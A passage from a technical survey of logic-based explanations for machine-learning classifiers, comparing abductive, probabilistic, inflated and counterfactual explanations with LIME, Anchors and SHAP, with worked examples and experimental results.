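Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025), in *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, later extended the method from computing single explanations to listing them, again for monotonic classifiers. Bousdira, Cooper and Hurault (2026), in *Formally Correct Search for Interpretable DNFs*, verified a SAT encoding, which solver proofs do not check. They use the encoding to search for a model in which every decision has an explanation with at most k features, for a small k, rather than to explain an existing model. In their experiments, these models were as accurate as random forests, so for some tasks choosing such a model may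 avoid the hard explanation problem.

For random forests, rozlynd's GitHub project *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer* contains an explainer defined and proved correct in Coq and extracted to OCaml. It uses the computer's own floating-point numbers, which could help to close the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. The project is unfinished, and the extracted program so far evaluates one forest written into its source code. A user would still need a verified way to import a trained forest.

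Several of these researchers belong to ForML, a French project described in *Formally Certified Reasoning in Machine Learning*. Its stated aim is to build software that is either proved correct or produces a certificate for each result. Certificates seem more realistic for now for forests and neural networks of practical size, because the same checker can be used even when solvers and explainers change.

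## Comparison with LIME, Anchors and Shapley values

The most popular explanation tools estimate which features matter without encoding the model in logic. If a model is small enough to encode, a solver can check these estimates, though the results of the check depend heavily on which inputs count as possible. Separately, critics object to the definition of Shapley values, even when a program computes the values exactly.

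### What the three tools compute

LIME (2016) makes altered copies of the instance, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the instance. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. If LIME used all eight of the lender's possible applicants and weighted them equally, the best fit would be x1/4 + x2/4 + 3x3/4. This fit predicts 0.5 for an applicant with an income, no debts and no guarantor, although the lender approves that applicant. LIME doesn't guarantee that its linear model agrees with the classifier or that the features with the largest coefficients force the decision. The coefficients also depend on which copies are sampled. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists one that estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs and another that focuses on samples near the boundary between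 classes.

In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin replaced the coefficients of LIME, their earlier method, with a rule such as "has an income and no debts". The rule's precision is the share of matching inputs that get the predicted class, and its coverage measures how many inputs match. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the tool searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. An abductive explanation has a precision of exactly 1 over the whole feature space, whereas Anchors allows exceptions and its guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the tool's sampling distribution.

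SHAP (2017) uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. Here the players are the features. Let φ(S) be the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on the features in S. With m features in the set F, the score of feature i is

Sv(i) = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · (φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S))

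The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in φ from fixing that feature, over all orders of fixing the features. The lender approves 5/8 of all possible applicants. At (1,1,1), the income and the clean record score 1/12 each and the guarantor scores 5/24, which add up to the difference of 3/8 between that average and φ(1,1,1) = 1. The Shapley formula has exponentially many terms, so the tool usually estimates the scores. Even exact scores don't identify a set of features that forces the decision.

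### Testing the tools with a solver

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* tested LIME and Anchors with the check from the previous section. The models were boosted trees with 50 trees per class and a depth of three, trained on five datasets about incomes, loans and reoffending. Both methods explained every distinct instance. LIME requires the number of features to return as an input, so this was set to the size of a known abductive explanation. In the table, "wrong" means that the features don't guarantee the prediction, and "redundant" means that they guarantee it but some are unnecessary.

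| Dataset | LIME: wrong | LIME: redundant | LIME: correct and minimal | Anchors: wrong | Anchors: redundant | Anchors: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| lending | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| compas | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
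| german | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Explanation length accounts for much of this. On the German credit data, Anchors fixed 2.2 of the 21 features on average, while the abductive explanations needed 9.0. On the lending data the averages were 1.3 and 1.4, so a short rule was usually enough.

A toy model that classifies animals, with one single-test tree per class, shows how an Anchors rule can fail. For a pit viper, which the model classifies as a reptile, Anchors returned "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". The toad in the dataset also fits this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Half of the rule is irrelevant because the model never tests for hair or teeth. The rule also omits the tail. An animal without a tail scores 0.0079 as an amphibian, but only −0.0445 as a reptile if it isn't venomous.

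The solver can repair such a rule by running the deletion loop, trying to drop the features outside the rule first. For the viper, this gives "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail". Every class except reptile then scores below −0.05, so the prediction holds whether or not the animal is venomous.

The percentages in the table treat a rule as wrong if it has a single exception anywhere in the feature space. That is a harsh standard for Anchors, which aims only for high precision. Also in 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured the precision itself. They encoded a binarised neural network, the rule and the set of allowed inputs as clauses, then used an approximate solution counter to compute

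precision = (matching inputs with the predicted class) / (all matching inputs)

The networks had about 25 neurons per layer, and the researchers tested 300 inputs from each of three datasets. With a threshold of 0.95, Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99. The precision found by counting inputs differed from the reported precision by an average of 0.34 for adult, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.13 for lending, mostly because Anchors' estimates were too high. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differed from the instance in at most half of the free features, the average differences fell to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

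These counts give every combination of feature values equal weight, including contradictory ones such as a husband who isn't married. Anchors bases its samples on the data, so part of the gap comes from different inputs rather than poor estimates. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters by extracting rules such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married" from the training data and making the solver ignore inputs that break them. For LIME and SHAP, they tested the set of features whose scores favoured the prediction. The table shows the share of explanations that passed, averaged over 62 versions of 24 datasets.

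| Tool | Inputs allowed | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | all | 6.1% | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| LIME | only those that fit the rules | 31.1% | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | all | 49.5% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| SHAP | only those that fit the rules | 91.7% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Anchors | all | 24.0% | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| Anchors | only those that fit the rules | 73.9% | 73.0% | 70.1% |

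Many of the counterexamples were therefore inputs that probably never occur. The rules held for over 99% of the held-out data but not all of it, so the solver may also have ignored some real counterexamples. SHAP may have led partly because the test chose its features by sign, which can produce a large set, and large sets are more likely to guarantee the prediction. Most of the correct explanations from all three tools contained unnecessary features.

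These experiments tested small models and the tools available in 2019 and 2022, so the percentages may not apply to newer variants. The argument against heuristic tools still relies on work from those years. In March 2026, Izza and colleagues wrote that heuristic explanations are often unstable and sensitive to noise, and they cited papers from 2019, 2020 and 2024 on the fundamental shortcomings of informal methods.

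### The case against Shapley values

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant to a decision if it occurs in no abductive explanation, and therefore in no contrastive one. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. This objection applies to exact Shapley values, whereas earlier critics had mostly blamed the tools' approximations. Researchers could study exact values once a polynomial-time algorithm existed for computing them on d-DNNF circuits.

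Marques-Silva and Huang use a decision tree with four yes/no features. At the input (0,0,0,0), changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone flips the class, so {2,3,4} is the only abductive explanation and feature 1 is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva later gave a smaller and more extreme example, a tree that outputs numbers. Features 1 and 2 are 0 or 1, and feature 3 is 0, 1 or 2.

- If x1 = 1, the output is 1/2.
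- If x1 = 0 and x3 is 0 or 2, the output is 0.
- If x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, the output is 9/2 when x2 = 0 and 9/4 when x2 = 1.

At (1,1,2) the output is 1/2. Fixing x1 guarantees it, and fixing the other two features doesn't, so {1} is the only abductive explanation. The Shapley value of feature 1 depends on how much fixing it changes the average output:

| Already fixed | Average before | Average after fixing x1 | Change | Weight | Contribution |
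|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 13/16 | 1/2 | −5/16 | 1/3 | −5/48 |
| x2 | 5/8 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/6 | −1/48 |
| x3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/6 | +2/48 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/3 | +4/48 |

The contributions add up to 0. The same calculation gives −1/16 for feature 2 and −1/4 for feature 3. The only feature that matters for the guarantee gets no score, and both irrelevant features get one. (The example as published treats outputs as equal if they differ by at most 1/2. With that tolerance {3} would also be an explanation, so the tolerance has to be smaller.)

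*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output can't change abruptly. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers two possible objections. Initial experiments suggested that having SHAP compare the instance with a fixed baseline input, instead of averaging, makes the problem worse. Counting only the smallest explanations doesn't help either, because every smallest explanation is also subset-minimal, so an irrelevant feature stays irrelevant.

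### Wrong function or different question?

The zero in the example depends on two outputs that are unrelated to the instance. If we replace these outputs, 9/2 and 9/4, with a and b, the score of feature 1 is (9 − a − 2b)/36. With a = b = 1, the score would be 1/6, although {1} would still be the only explanation. This suggests that the problem is the characteristic function φ, not Shapley's formula. Averaging outputs is particularly hard to justify when they are class labels, because the numbers assigned to the classes are arbitrary.

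One remedy is to average instead a quantity that is 1 if the output matches the instance's and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then scores 1/2 and the others score 0. With two classes labelled 0 and 1, however, this change either leaves the scores unchanged or reverses their signs, so it can't fix the rankings that Marques-Silva and Huang criticise in yes/no classifiers.

The same problem occurs in a milder form with the lender's refusal of (1,0,0). The only abductive explanation for the refusal is {2,3}, so the income is irrelevant, but it still has a Shapley value of +1/12. The values for the debts and the missing guarantor are −7/24 and −5/12.

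But that score is informative. Knowing that an applicant has an income raises the chance of approval from 5/8 to 3/4, and if this applicant cleared the debts, the income would decide the outcome. The income therefore counts in the applicant's favour even though it plays no part in forcing the refusal. Shapley values measure how feature values shift the average output, while abductive explanations identify feature values that are enough to determine the class. The counterexamples show that a SHAP ranking can't be read as a list of what the decision depends on, but they don't show that the average effects are wrong.

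### Scores built from explanations

Someone who wants scores that agree with abductive explanations can set the characteristic function to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature i then always scores 0. If S ∪ {i} guarantees the prediction, it contains an abductive explanation. That explanation can't include i, so S also guarantees the prediction.

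*Shapley Revisited* (2025) studies this function for databases, with facts as the features and the answer to a query as the prediction. It also proposes a simpler score, in which each minimal set of facts is worth one point, split equally among its members. For a classifier, the score of feature i is the sum of 1/|X| over all abductive explanations X that contain i. This score is also a Shapley value, for the function that counts the abductive explanations contained in a set of features S.

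Formal feature attribution is simpler still. It is the share of abductive explanations that contain the feature:

FFA(i) = (number of abductive explanations containing i) / (number of abductive explanations)

If we treat abductive explanations as minimal winning coalitions in a vote, this score is proportional to a power index from voting theory. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) cites Holler and Packel's 1983 analysis of that index.

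The scores for the lender's two decisions are:

| Score | (1,1,1): income | (1,1,1): no debts | (1,1,1): guarantor | (1,0,0): income | (1,0,0): debts | (1,0,0): no guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, exact | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 | 1/12 | −7/24 | −5/12 |
| Shapley value of "guarantees the prediction" | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One point per explanation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
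| Formal feature attribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of contrastive explanations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* calls formal feature attribution unbiased, in the sense that the order in which a solver tries the features can't affect it. But giving every abductive explanation the same weight is also a choice. At (1,1,1), the guarantor scores no higher than the income, even though the guarantor alone is enough for the decision and the income alone isn't. Counting contrastive explanations instead would rank the guarantor first.

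Near-duplicate features distort the score further. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a guarantor, and anyone who has no debts and can show at least one of ten documents. An applicant with all of these has 11 abductive explanations. The guarantor appears in one and the absence of debts in ten, so they score 1/11 and 10/11. Adding more documents to the list and to the application would push the guarantor's score towards zero, although a guarantor alone would still be enough for approval.

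The one-point score has the same weakness. *Shapley Revisited* observes that three sets of two facts outweigh a single fact that is enough alone, and offers other weights that always give priority to either the smallest sets or the largest number of sets. It finds no conceptual reason to prefer simple sums over the function that tests for a guarantee. The Shapley formula alone therefore doesn't determine the scores, since someone still has to choose the function whose value it divides.

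Formal feature attribution also takes a lot of computation, because it requires every abductive explanation. For the applicant who meets none of the 40 conditions in the lender's 20 rules, that means listing over a million explanations to find that each condition is in exactly half of them. A partial list gives an estimate, but the estimate depends on which explanations the solver finds first. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, also point out that, in practice, many more features have non-zero scores than appear in a single abductive explanation.

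### What heuristic tools do better

LIME, Anchors and SHAP's general method only need to run the model, so a customer or regulator who can send inputs to a company's model can use these methods without seeing its weights. A formal explainer needs the trained model itself. The three methods also work on networks much larger than those for which *FAME* found minimal explanations, which had roughly 1,000 neurons.

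However, they aren't always faster on small models. Yu and colleagues measured the average time per explanation in milliseconds, with the formal method computing up to 20 explanations for each instance.

| Model | Abductive explanation | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 2 | 3,755 | 42,555 | 3,800 |
| Boosted trees, 25 per class | 80 | 98 | 6 | 351 |
| Binarised networks | 196 | 15,607 | 183,058 | 11,384 |

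The largest of these networks had hidden layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 neurons. On much bigger models, the heuristic tools become faster than a solver, because their running time grows with the time it takes to run the model, while a solver's can grow exponentially with the model's size.

The rules that Anchors produces can have exceptions but still help people. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort with Anchors than with linear explanations or no explanation. The study didn't include abductive explanations, which are often longer than Anchors' rules.

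When a model can be encoded in logic, the heuristic and logic-based approaches can be used together. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* reports that checking a heuristic explanation took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on average for four of the five datasets, and repairing a wrong one took 0.12 to 0.41 seconds. On the German credit data, the check took 1.33 seconds and the repair took 8.26 seconds, while Anchors took 0.39 seconds to produce the rule.

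## Variants for dependent features, long explanations and ranges of values

An abductive explanation covers every input in the declared feature space, allows no exceptions and fixes each of its features at one exact value. Critics object to all three properties because some of the inputs can never occur, many explanations are too long to read, and an explanation that fixes an applicant's age at 41 doesn't apply to anyone aged 42. Researchers have answered each objection with a variant of the definition, but the resulting explanations are usually harder to compute or have a weaker guarantee.

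### Inputs that cannot occur

Suppose a lender offers a first-time buyer's loan to anyone who neither owns a home nor has a mortgage. For an applicant with neither, the only abductive explanation contains both features, because changing either one could change the decision. But if nobody can have a mortgage without owning a home, and the solver excludes that combination, not owning a home is enough by itself.

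This takes only a small change to the entailment check. The encoder adds the constraints C to the formula, which becomes t ∧ C ∧ Enc(κ ≠ c). Constraints can only remove counterexamples, so an abductive explanation computed without C still guarantees the class, though some of its features may now be unnecessary.

The same constraint can also create misleading explanations. Suppose another lender asks about both home ownership and mortgages but bases its decision only on the mortgage. Without the constraint, the explanation for an applicant with neither is "no mortgage". With it, "no home" also counts as an explanation, because it implies "no mortgage". That explanation does guarantee the decision, but this lender never uses home ownership. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous and show that there can be exponentially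 many. In one of their examples, the class is the value of the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least half of the others are. With 21 features, all true, the decision has 184,757 explanations.

To fix this, they compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. A coverage-based explanation must guarantee the class, and no other set of feature values that guarantees it may cover all the same inputs and more. For the lender who only looks at the mortgage, "no mortgage" covers applicants with and without a home. "No home" covers only those without one, so the definition rejects it. In the example with 21 features, only the last feature remains.

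Coverage alone doesn't remove every redundant feature. For the first-time buyer's loan, "no home" covers the same applicants as "no home and no mortgage", so Cooper and Amgoud also define a minimal version, which keeps only "no home". If two features always change together, either can explain the decision, and a "preferred" version keeps just one of them. Of the versions defined over all possible inputs, only the preferred one has all seven properties that Cooper and Amgoud say explanations should have. However, the definition doesn't specify which of two equivalent explanations to keep, so if a job title coincided exactly with sex among the possible applicants, a lender that discriminates by sex could report the job title instead.

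Explanations under the new definitions are also harder to compute. Testing whether a set guarantees the class is coNP-complete, while testing whether it is a coverage-based explanation is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in Π₂ᵖ have the form "for all … there is", whereas the search for smallest explanations has the reverse form, "there is … for all".

### Known constraints or a sample of data

Someone has to supply the constraints, and an expert's list may be incomplete. Cooper and Amgoud instead treat a sample of data as if it were the whole feature space. A set of features is sufficient if every row in the sample that matches the instance on those features has the predicted class. This test needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for a model that nobody can encode in logic. For n features and r rows, the computational complexities compare as follows.

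| Explanation | Inputs considered | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | all possible inputs | about n solver calls |
| Coverage-based | all possible inputs | n tests, each Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Abductive | sample | time proportional to r·n² |
| Coverage-based | sample | time proportional to r²·n² |

Explanations based on a sample can contradict each other when applied to new cases, as an example from Cooper and Amgoud shows. A lender approves anyone who meets both conditions 1 and 2 or both conditions 3 and 4. In a sample of six applicants, everyone who meets condition 1 also meets condition 2, so "meets condition 1" counts as an explanation for an approval. Everyone in the sample who fails condition 4 was refused, so "fails condition 4" counts as an explanation for a refusal. A new applicant who meets condition 1 and fails condition 4 matches both explanations.

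This can't happen when explanations cover all possible inputs, because the new applicant would then have to belong to both classes. Cooper and Amgoud call this property coherence, and all their sample-based versions lack it. The rules that Yu and colleagues extracted from training data are a compromise, because the solver can still consider inputs outside the sample.

### Allowing a few exceptions

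Explanations of the forest for the sonar data fixed 36 of 60 features on average. A probabilistic explanation can be much shorter because it allows exceptions. A set X is a weak probabilistic explanation for a threshold δ if

Pr(κ(x) = c | x_i = v_i for every i ∈ X) ≥ δ

The probability usually gives every input in the feature space equal weight, and δ = 1 recovers the original definition.

When δ is below 1, fixing another feature can lower the probability, as it did for the lender's refusal of (1,0,0). The deletion algorithm can therefore keep a feature that later deletions make unnecessary. Repeating the loop until a full pass deletes nothing gives a locally minimal explanation, in which removing any one feature takes the probability below δ.

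A locally minimal explanation can contain a smaller one. Suppose a form asks for an applicant's number of past loans and number of past lenders, each from 0 to 9. A program accepts the form if both numbers are zero or neither is, since any other combination is contradictory. Take a form with two zeros and δ = 0.8. Fixing both numbers guarantees acceptance, while freeing either one reduces the probability to 10%, so the pair is locally minimal. But if both are free, the program accepts 82 of the 100 possible forms, so the empty set also meets the threshold. Finding such a set may require removing several features at once, and there are exponentially many combinations to try.

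In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that locally minimal explanations were usually subset-minimal in practice for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and decision graphs. Izza and colleagues (2023) reported a share of 99.8% for decision trees, but their algorithm makes only one pass over the features, so it doesn't guarantee even local minimality.

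Each check is also harder, because it has to count counterexamples instead of looking for one. For a classifier given as a Boolean circuit, finding a smallest probabilistic explanation is NP^PP-complete. Izza, Huang and their co-authors consider this class, which combines guessing with counting, almost certainly out of reach for current solvers. They show that finding a locally minimal explanation takes only polynomial time for decision trees.

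For larger models, Izza and colleagues estimated the probability in two ways. For random forests, with δ = 0.95, they fixed the chosen features, drew random values for the others and ran the model on each sample. By a standard bound, 738 samples put a single estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. For binarised networks, with δ = 0.99, they used an approximate solution counter, which is slower but more accurate.

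| Model and dataset | Abductive: length | Abductive: seconds | Probabilistic: length | Probabilistic: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, ionosphere | 21.5 | 0.06 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Forest, German credit | 12.3 | 0.36 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Forest, soybean | 15.6 | 2.05 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| Forest, congressional votes | 5.6 | 0.07 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Forest, parity5+5 | 6.8 | 0.23 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Network, digits 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 0.51 | 10.1 | 345 |
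| Network, digits 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 0.47 | 12.0 | 28 |

Three features are far easier to read than 21. The parity data shows the limits of the approach, because flipping any relevant input to a parity function changes the result, so leaving one free makes both outcomes equally likely. For the digits 0 and 8, 11 of 100 explanations didn't finish within the time limit.

Sampling errors may also have caused some sets to be wrongly accepted as explanations. On one decision-tree dataset, the sampled explanations averaged 5.3 features, fewer than the average of 5.4 that an exact method had found for the smallest explanations.

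There can be many exceptions. An explanation that fixes three of 16 votes leaves 8,192 possible voting records, and a threshold of 95% allows up to 409 of them to have the other class. Those records might matter to a regulator looking for rare but serious errors.

Probabilistic explanations also lack coherence. With δ = 0.7, "has an income" explains the original lender's approval of (1,1,0), and "has no guarantor" explains its refusal of (1,0,0). For each explanation, 75% of the applicants who match it get the decision it explains, yet both of these applicants match both explanations. The probabilities also include impossible inputs unless constraints exclude them. The explanation is empty whenever the predicted class makes up at least a share δ of the feature space.

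### Ranges instead of exact values

An inflated explanation lets each fixed feature take any value in a set, usually an interval around its actual value. Every input whose values lie in these sets must get the predicted class, and no set can be enlarged without breaking this guarantee. Neighbourhood-restricted explanations instead limit how far the free features can move.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) describe, in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, a model that predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the abductive explanation fixes both values. The inflated explanation allows any age from 60 to 80 and any weight from 80 to 150 kg, where 80 and 150 are the highest values in the feature space.

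Widening the range of one feature can limit how far another can be widened. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 100, where each can be between 0 and 100, and an applicant has 70 of each. If the income range is extended down to 30, the savings range can't extend below 70, and the two ranges together cover 21% of all combinations. Extending both ranges down to 50 instead would cover 25%.

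An earlier method widened each range in small steps and called a solver after every step, which took many calls. A step that went too far ended the search early and left the range narrower than necessary. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) instead uses an optimisation solver to find the nearest value at which the class changes, and ends the range just short of it. Its Onestep method does this once for each end of each range, so widening the first feature's range can leave no room to widen the others, as happens with income above.

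Their Twostep method widens each range in two passes, first by a fraction p of the available distance and then as far as possible. With p = 0.5, the first pass lowers the income limit to 50 and the savings limit to 60. The second lowers the income limit to 40 and leaves the savings limit at 60. The result covers 24% of all combinations, close to the best possible 25%.

The next table shows how many records from the dataset the average explanation covered for small neural networks, with p = 0.25.

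| Dataset | Features | Records | Onestep: covered | Onestep: seconds | Twostep: covered | Twostep: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion | 4 | 748 | 149.55 | 0.14 | 157.78 | 0.16 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 25.15 | 0.16 | 33.34 | 0.20 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 7.42 | 0.26 | 8.90 | 0.38 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.46 | 0.34 | 2.52 | 0.52 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
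| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.01 | 1.94 | 1.01 | 4.02 |

Rocha Filho and colleagues report an improvement in coverage of up to 72.60%. This figure comes from the glass data, where it amounts to about one extra record per explanation. On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the average network explanation covered almost no records besides the one it explained. Coverage shrinks quickly when many ranges must hold at once. If 13 features each keep half of their values, the explanation covers only 1/8,192 of the feature space.

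### The most general explanation

For tree ensembles, Izza and colleagues search for the inflated explanation with the largest coverage of all. A tree ensemble only compares features with thresholds, so there are finitely many ranges to consider. The search resembles the one for a smallest explanation:

1. An optimiser picks the largest combination of ranges that contains the instance and that no earlier counterexample has ruled out.
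2. A MaxSAT solver looks for an input within these ranges that gets another class.
3. If there is none, the search ends. Otherwise, a new constraint excludes every combination of ranges that covers the counterexample, and the search returns to step 1.

For the Iris flower with a petal width of 0.2 cm, the first candidate allows every value of every feature. The solver might find a counterexample with a petal width of 0.8 cm and the other measurements unchanged, which the forest classifies as Versicolor. The only way to exclude it is to end the petal-width range at the threshold of 0.75 cm. The next candidate does this, still allows any value for the other features, and has no counterexamples. Each candidate is the largest one left, so the first without counterexamples is the most general explanation.

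The experiments used 25 instances per dataset. These are the results for majority-vote forests on five of the 12 datasets, with coverage given as a share of the feature space.

| Dataset | Features | Ordinary inflated: coverage | Ordinary inflated: seconds | Most general: coverage | Most general: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| appendicitis | 7 | 5.30% | 0.16 | 18.44% | 97.23 |
| banknote | 4 | 11.84% | 0.12 | 24.11% | 20.98 |
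| ann-thyroid | 21 | 2.59% | 0.41 | 8.94% | 2.19 |
| iris | 4 | 9.65% | 0.20 | 9.85% | 0.63 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 1.51% | 0.27 | 3.49% | 196.06 |

On half of the datasets, the most general explanations covered at least twice as much on average. Every search finished within the 15-minute limit when the optimiser in step 1 was an integer programming solver, but at least 20 of the 25 searches on the wine data did not finish in time when it was a MaxSAT solver.

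The most general explanation doesn't necessarily apply to the most people, because a large share of the feature space may contain few real cases. Separate ranges also describe some rules poorly. The lender who adds income and savings approves half of all combinations, but no explanation made of one income range and one savings range can cover more than half of the approved combinations.

### What would have to change

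A contrastive explanation identifies features that can change the decision but doesn't give their new values. Other tools return one example, an altered input that gets a different class. An applicant who matches the example exactly will succeed, but can't tell from it what happens if another feature changes too.

In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues introduced formal counterfactual explanations, which specify the features to change, their new values, and the features to keep. If the applicant makes the changes and keeps those features, the class is guaranteed to change, whatever values the other features take. The refused applicant (1,0,0) has an income, some debts and no guarantor. One counterfactual explanation is to clear the debts and keep the income, with or without a guarantor. Another is to find a guarantor, whatever happens to the income and the debts.

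The minimal sets of features to change are exactly the contrastive explanations, so existing algorithms can find them. For the refused applicant, the program first finds the contrastive explanation {2} and the approved input (1,1,0). It then runs the deletion loop on that input and finds {1,2} as an abductive explanation of the approval. Of these two features, the applicant changes feature 2 and keeps feature 1, the income.

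The loop doesn't need to test the changed features, because every explanation of the new class must include all of them. If an explanation left one out, restoring that feature's original value would preserve the new class, so a smaller change would have been enough. But a contrastive explanation is minimal, so no smaller change is enough.

Philosophers who follow Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis judge a counterfactual by *all* the closest situations in which its condition holds. Ignatiev and colleagues also implemented this stricter version, which lists every input that changes the class by altering the fewest features. On boosted trees, 428 of 3,755 runs failed to finish within five minutes, and one completed run listed 17,697 inputs. Runs for the new counterfactuals always finished, taking 2.1 seconds on average.

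They also compared the method with three tools that return a single example.

| Method | Boosted trees: features changed | Boosted trees: seconds | Neural networks: features changed | Neural networks: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal counterfactual | 1.97 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 0.31 |
| DiCE | 2.31 | 0.48 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 5.52 | 9.84 | 27.55 |
| Wachter's method | 20.59 | 41.13 | 20.12 | 4.16 |

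DiCE needs nearly as few changes and is faster on boosted trees, so the main advantage of the formal method is its guarantee. But for neural networks, the guarantee required keeping an average of 20.6 features unchanged, on datasets with about 27 features. Someone told to change two things and keep 20 others unchanged has little more freedom than someone given a single example. The definition also doesn't distinguish features that people can change, such as debts, from those they can't, such as age.

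### One language for many questions

Researchers have usually designed a separate algorithm for each kind of explanation. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) instead propose a query language, ExplAIner, in which a user can state many kinds of explanation as logical formulas. The language covers models with yes/no features and two classes.

The formulas refer to partial inputs, in which some features are blank. The language has four basic relations:

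- y ⊆ x: x agrees with y wherever y has a value.
- y ≼ x: y has at most as many values as x.
- AllPos(y): the model answers yes for every way of filling in y's blanks.
- AllNeg(y): the model answers no for every way of filling in y's blanks.

For an approved applicant x, y is a weak abductive explanation if y ⊆ x and AllPos(y) both hold. A weak abductive explanation y is an abductive explanation if no weak abductive explanation z satisfies z ⊂ y, where ⊂ is the strict form of ⊆. A smallest explanation is defined in the same way, with ≺, the strict form of ≼, in place of ⊂.

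An earlier language, FOIL, could not compare explanations by their number of values. Arenas and colleagues prove that it therefore can't define smallest explanations, even for decision trees. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets every condition on list A or every condition on list B. An applicant who meets all the conditions on both lists has two abductive explanations, one for each list. Any fixed FOIL formula fails to identify the shorter one if the lists are long enough and differ in length by one. FOIL can also express queries that are too hard to answer with a polynomial number of SAT calls, even on decision trees.

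ExplAIner restricts how formulas can combine quantifiers, so a fixed number of SAT calls is enough to answer a given query, provided that AllPos and AllNeg can be checked in polynomial time. A related language computes explanations instead of testing them. It lets the user state which explanations are preferable, and needs a polynomial number of SAT calls. Users can also ask in ExplAIner which features occur in every explanation, or how much can change without affecting the decision. For instance, the refused applicant (1,0,0) could lose the income and clear the debts and still be refused.

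Decision trees and d-DNNF circuits meet the condition on AllPos and AllNeg. Random forests and neural networks don't, unless P = NP, because AllPos and AllNeg are entailment checks. Arenas and colleagues don't express probabilistic or inflated explanations in the language.

### Evidence from users

Most of these variants aim to make explanations more useful to people, but no study seems to have tested any of them on people. The experiments measured length, coverage and running time on public datasets, and none of the papers describes a lender or hospital using the method. To support the claim that concise explanations are easier to understand, Rocha Filho and colleagues cite a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, which is about the limits of short-term memory, not explanations of software.

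In the user study of Anchors, people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs. The same design could test whether people predict a model better from three features with a 5% error rate than from 21 features with none. It could also test whether ranges help, since people can only apply an explanation to cases it covers.
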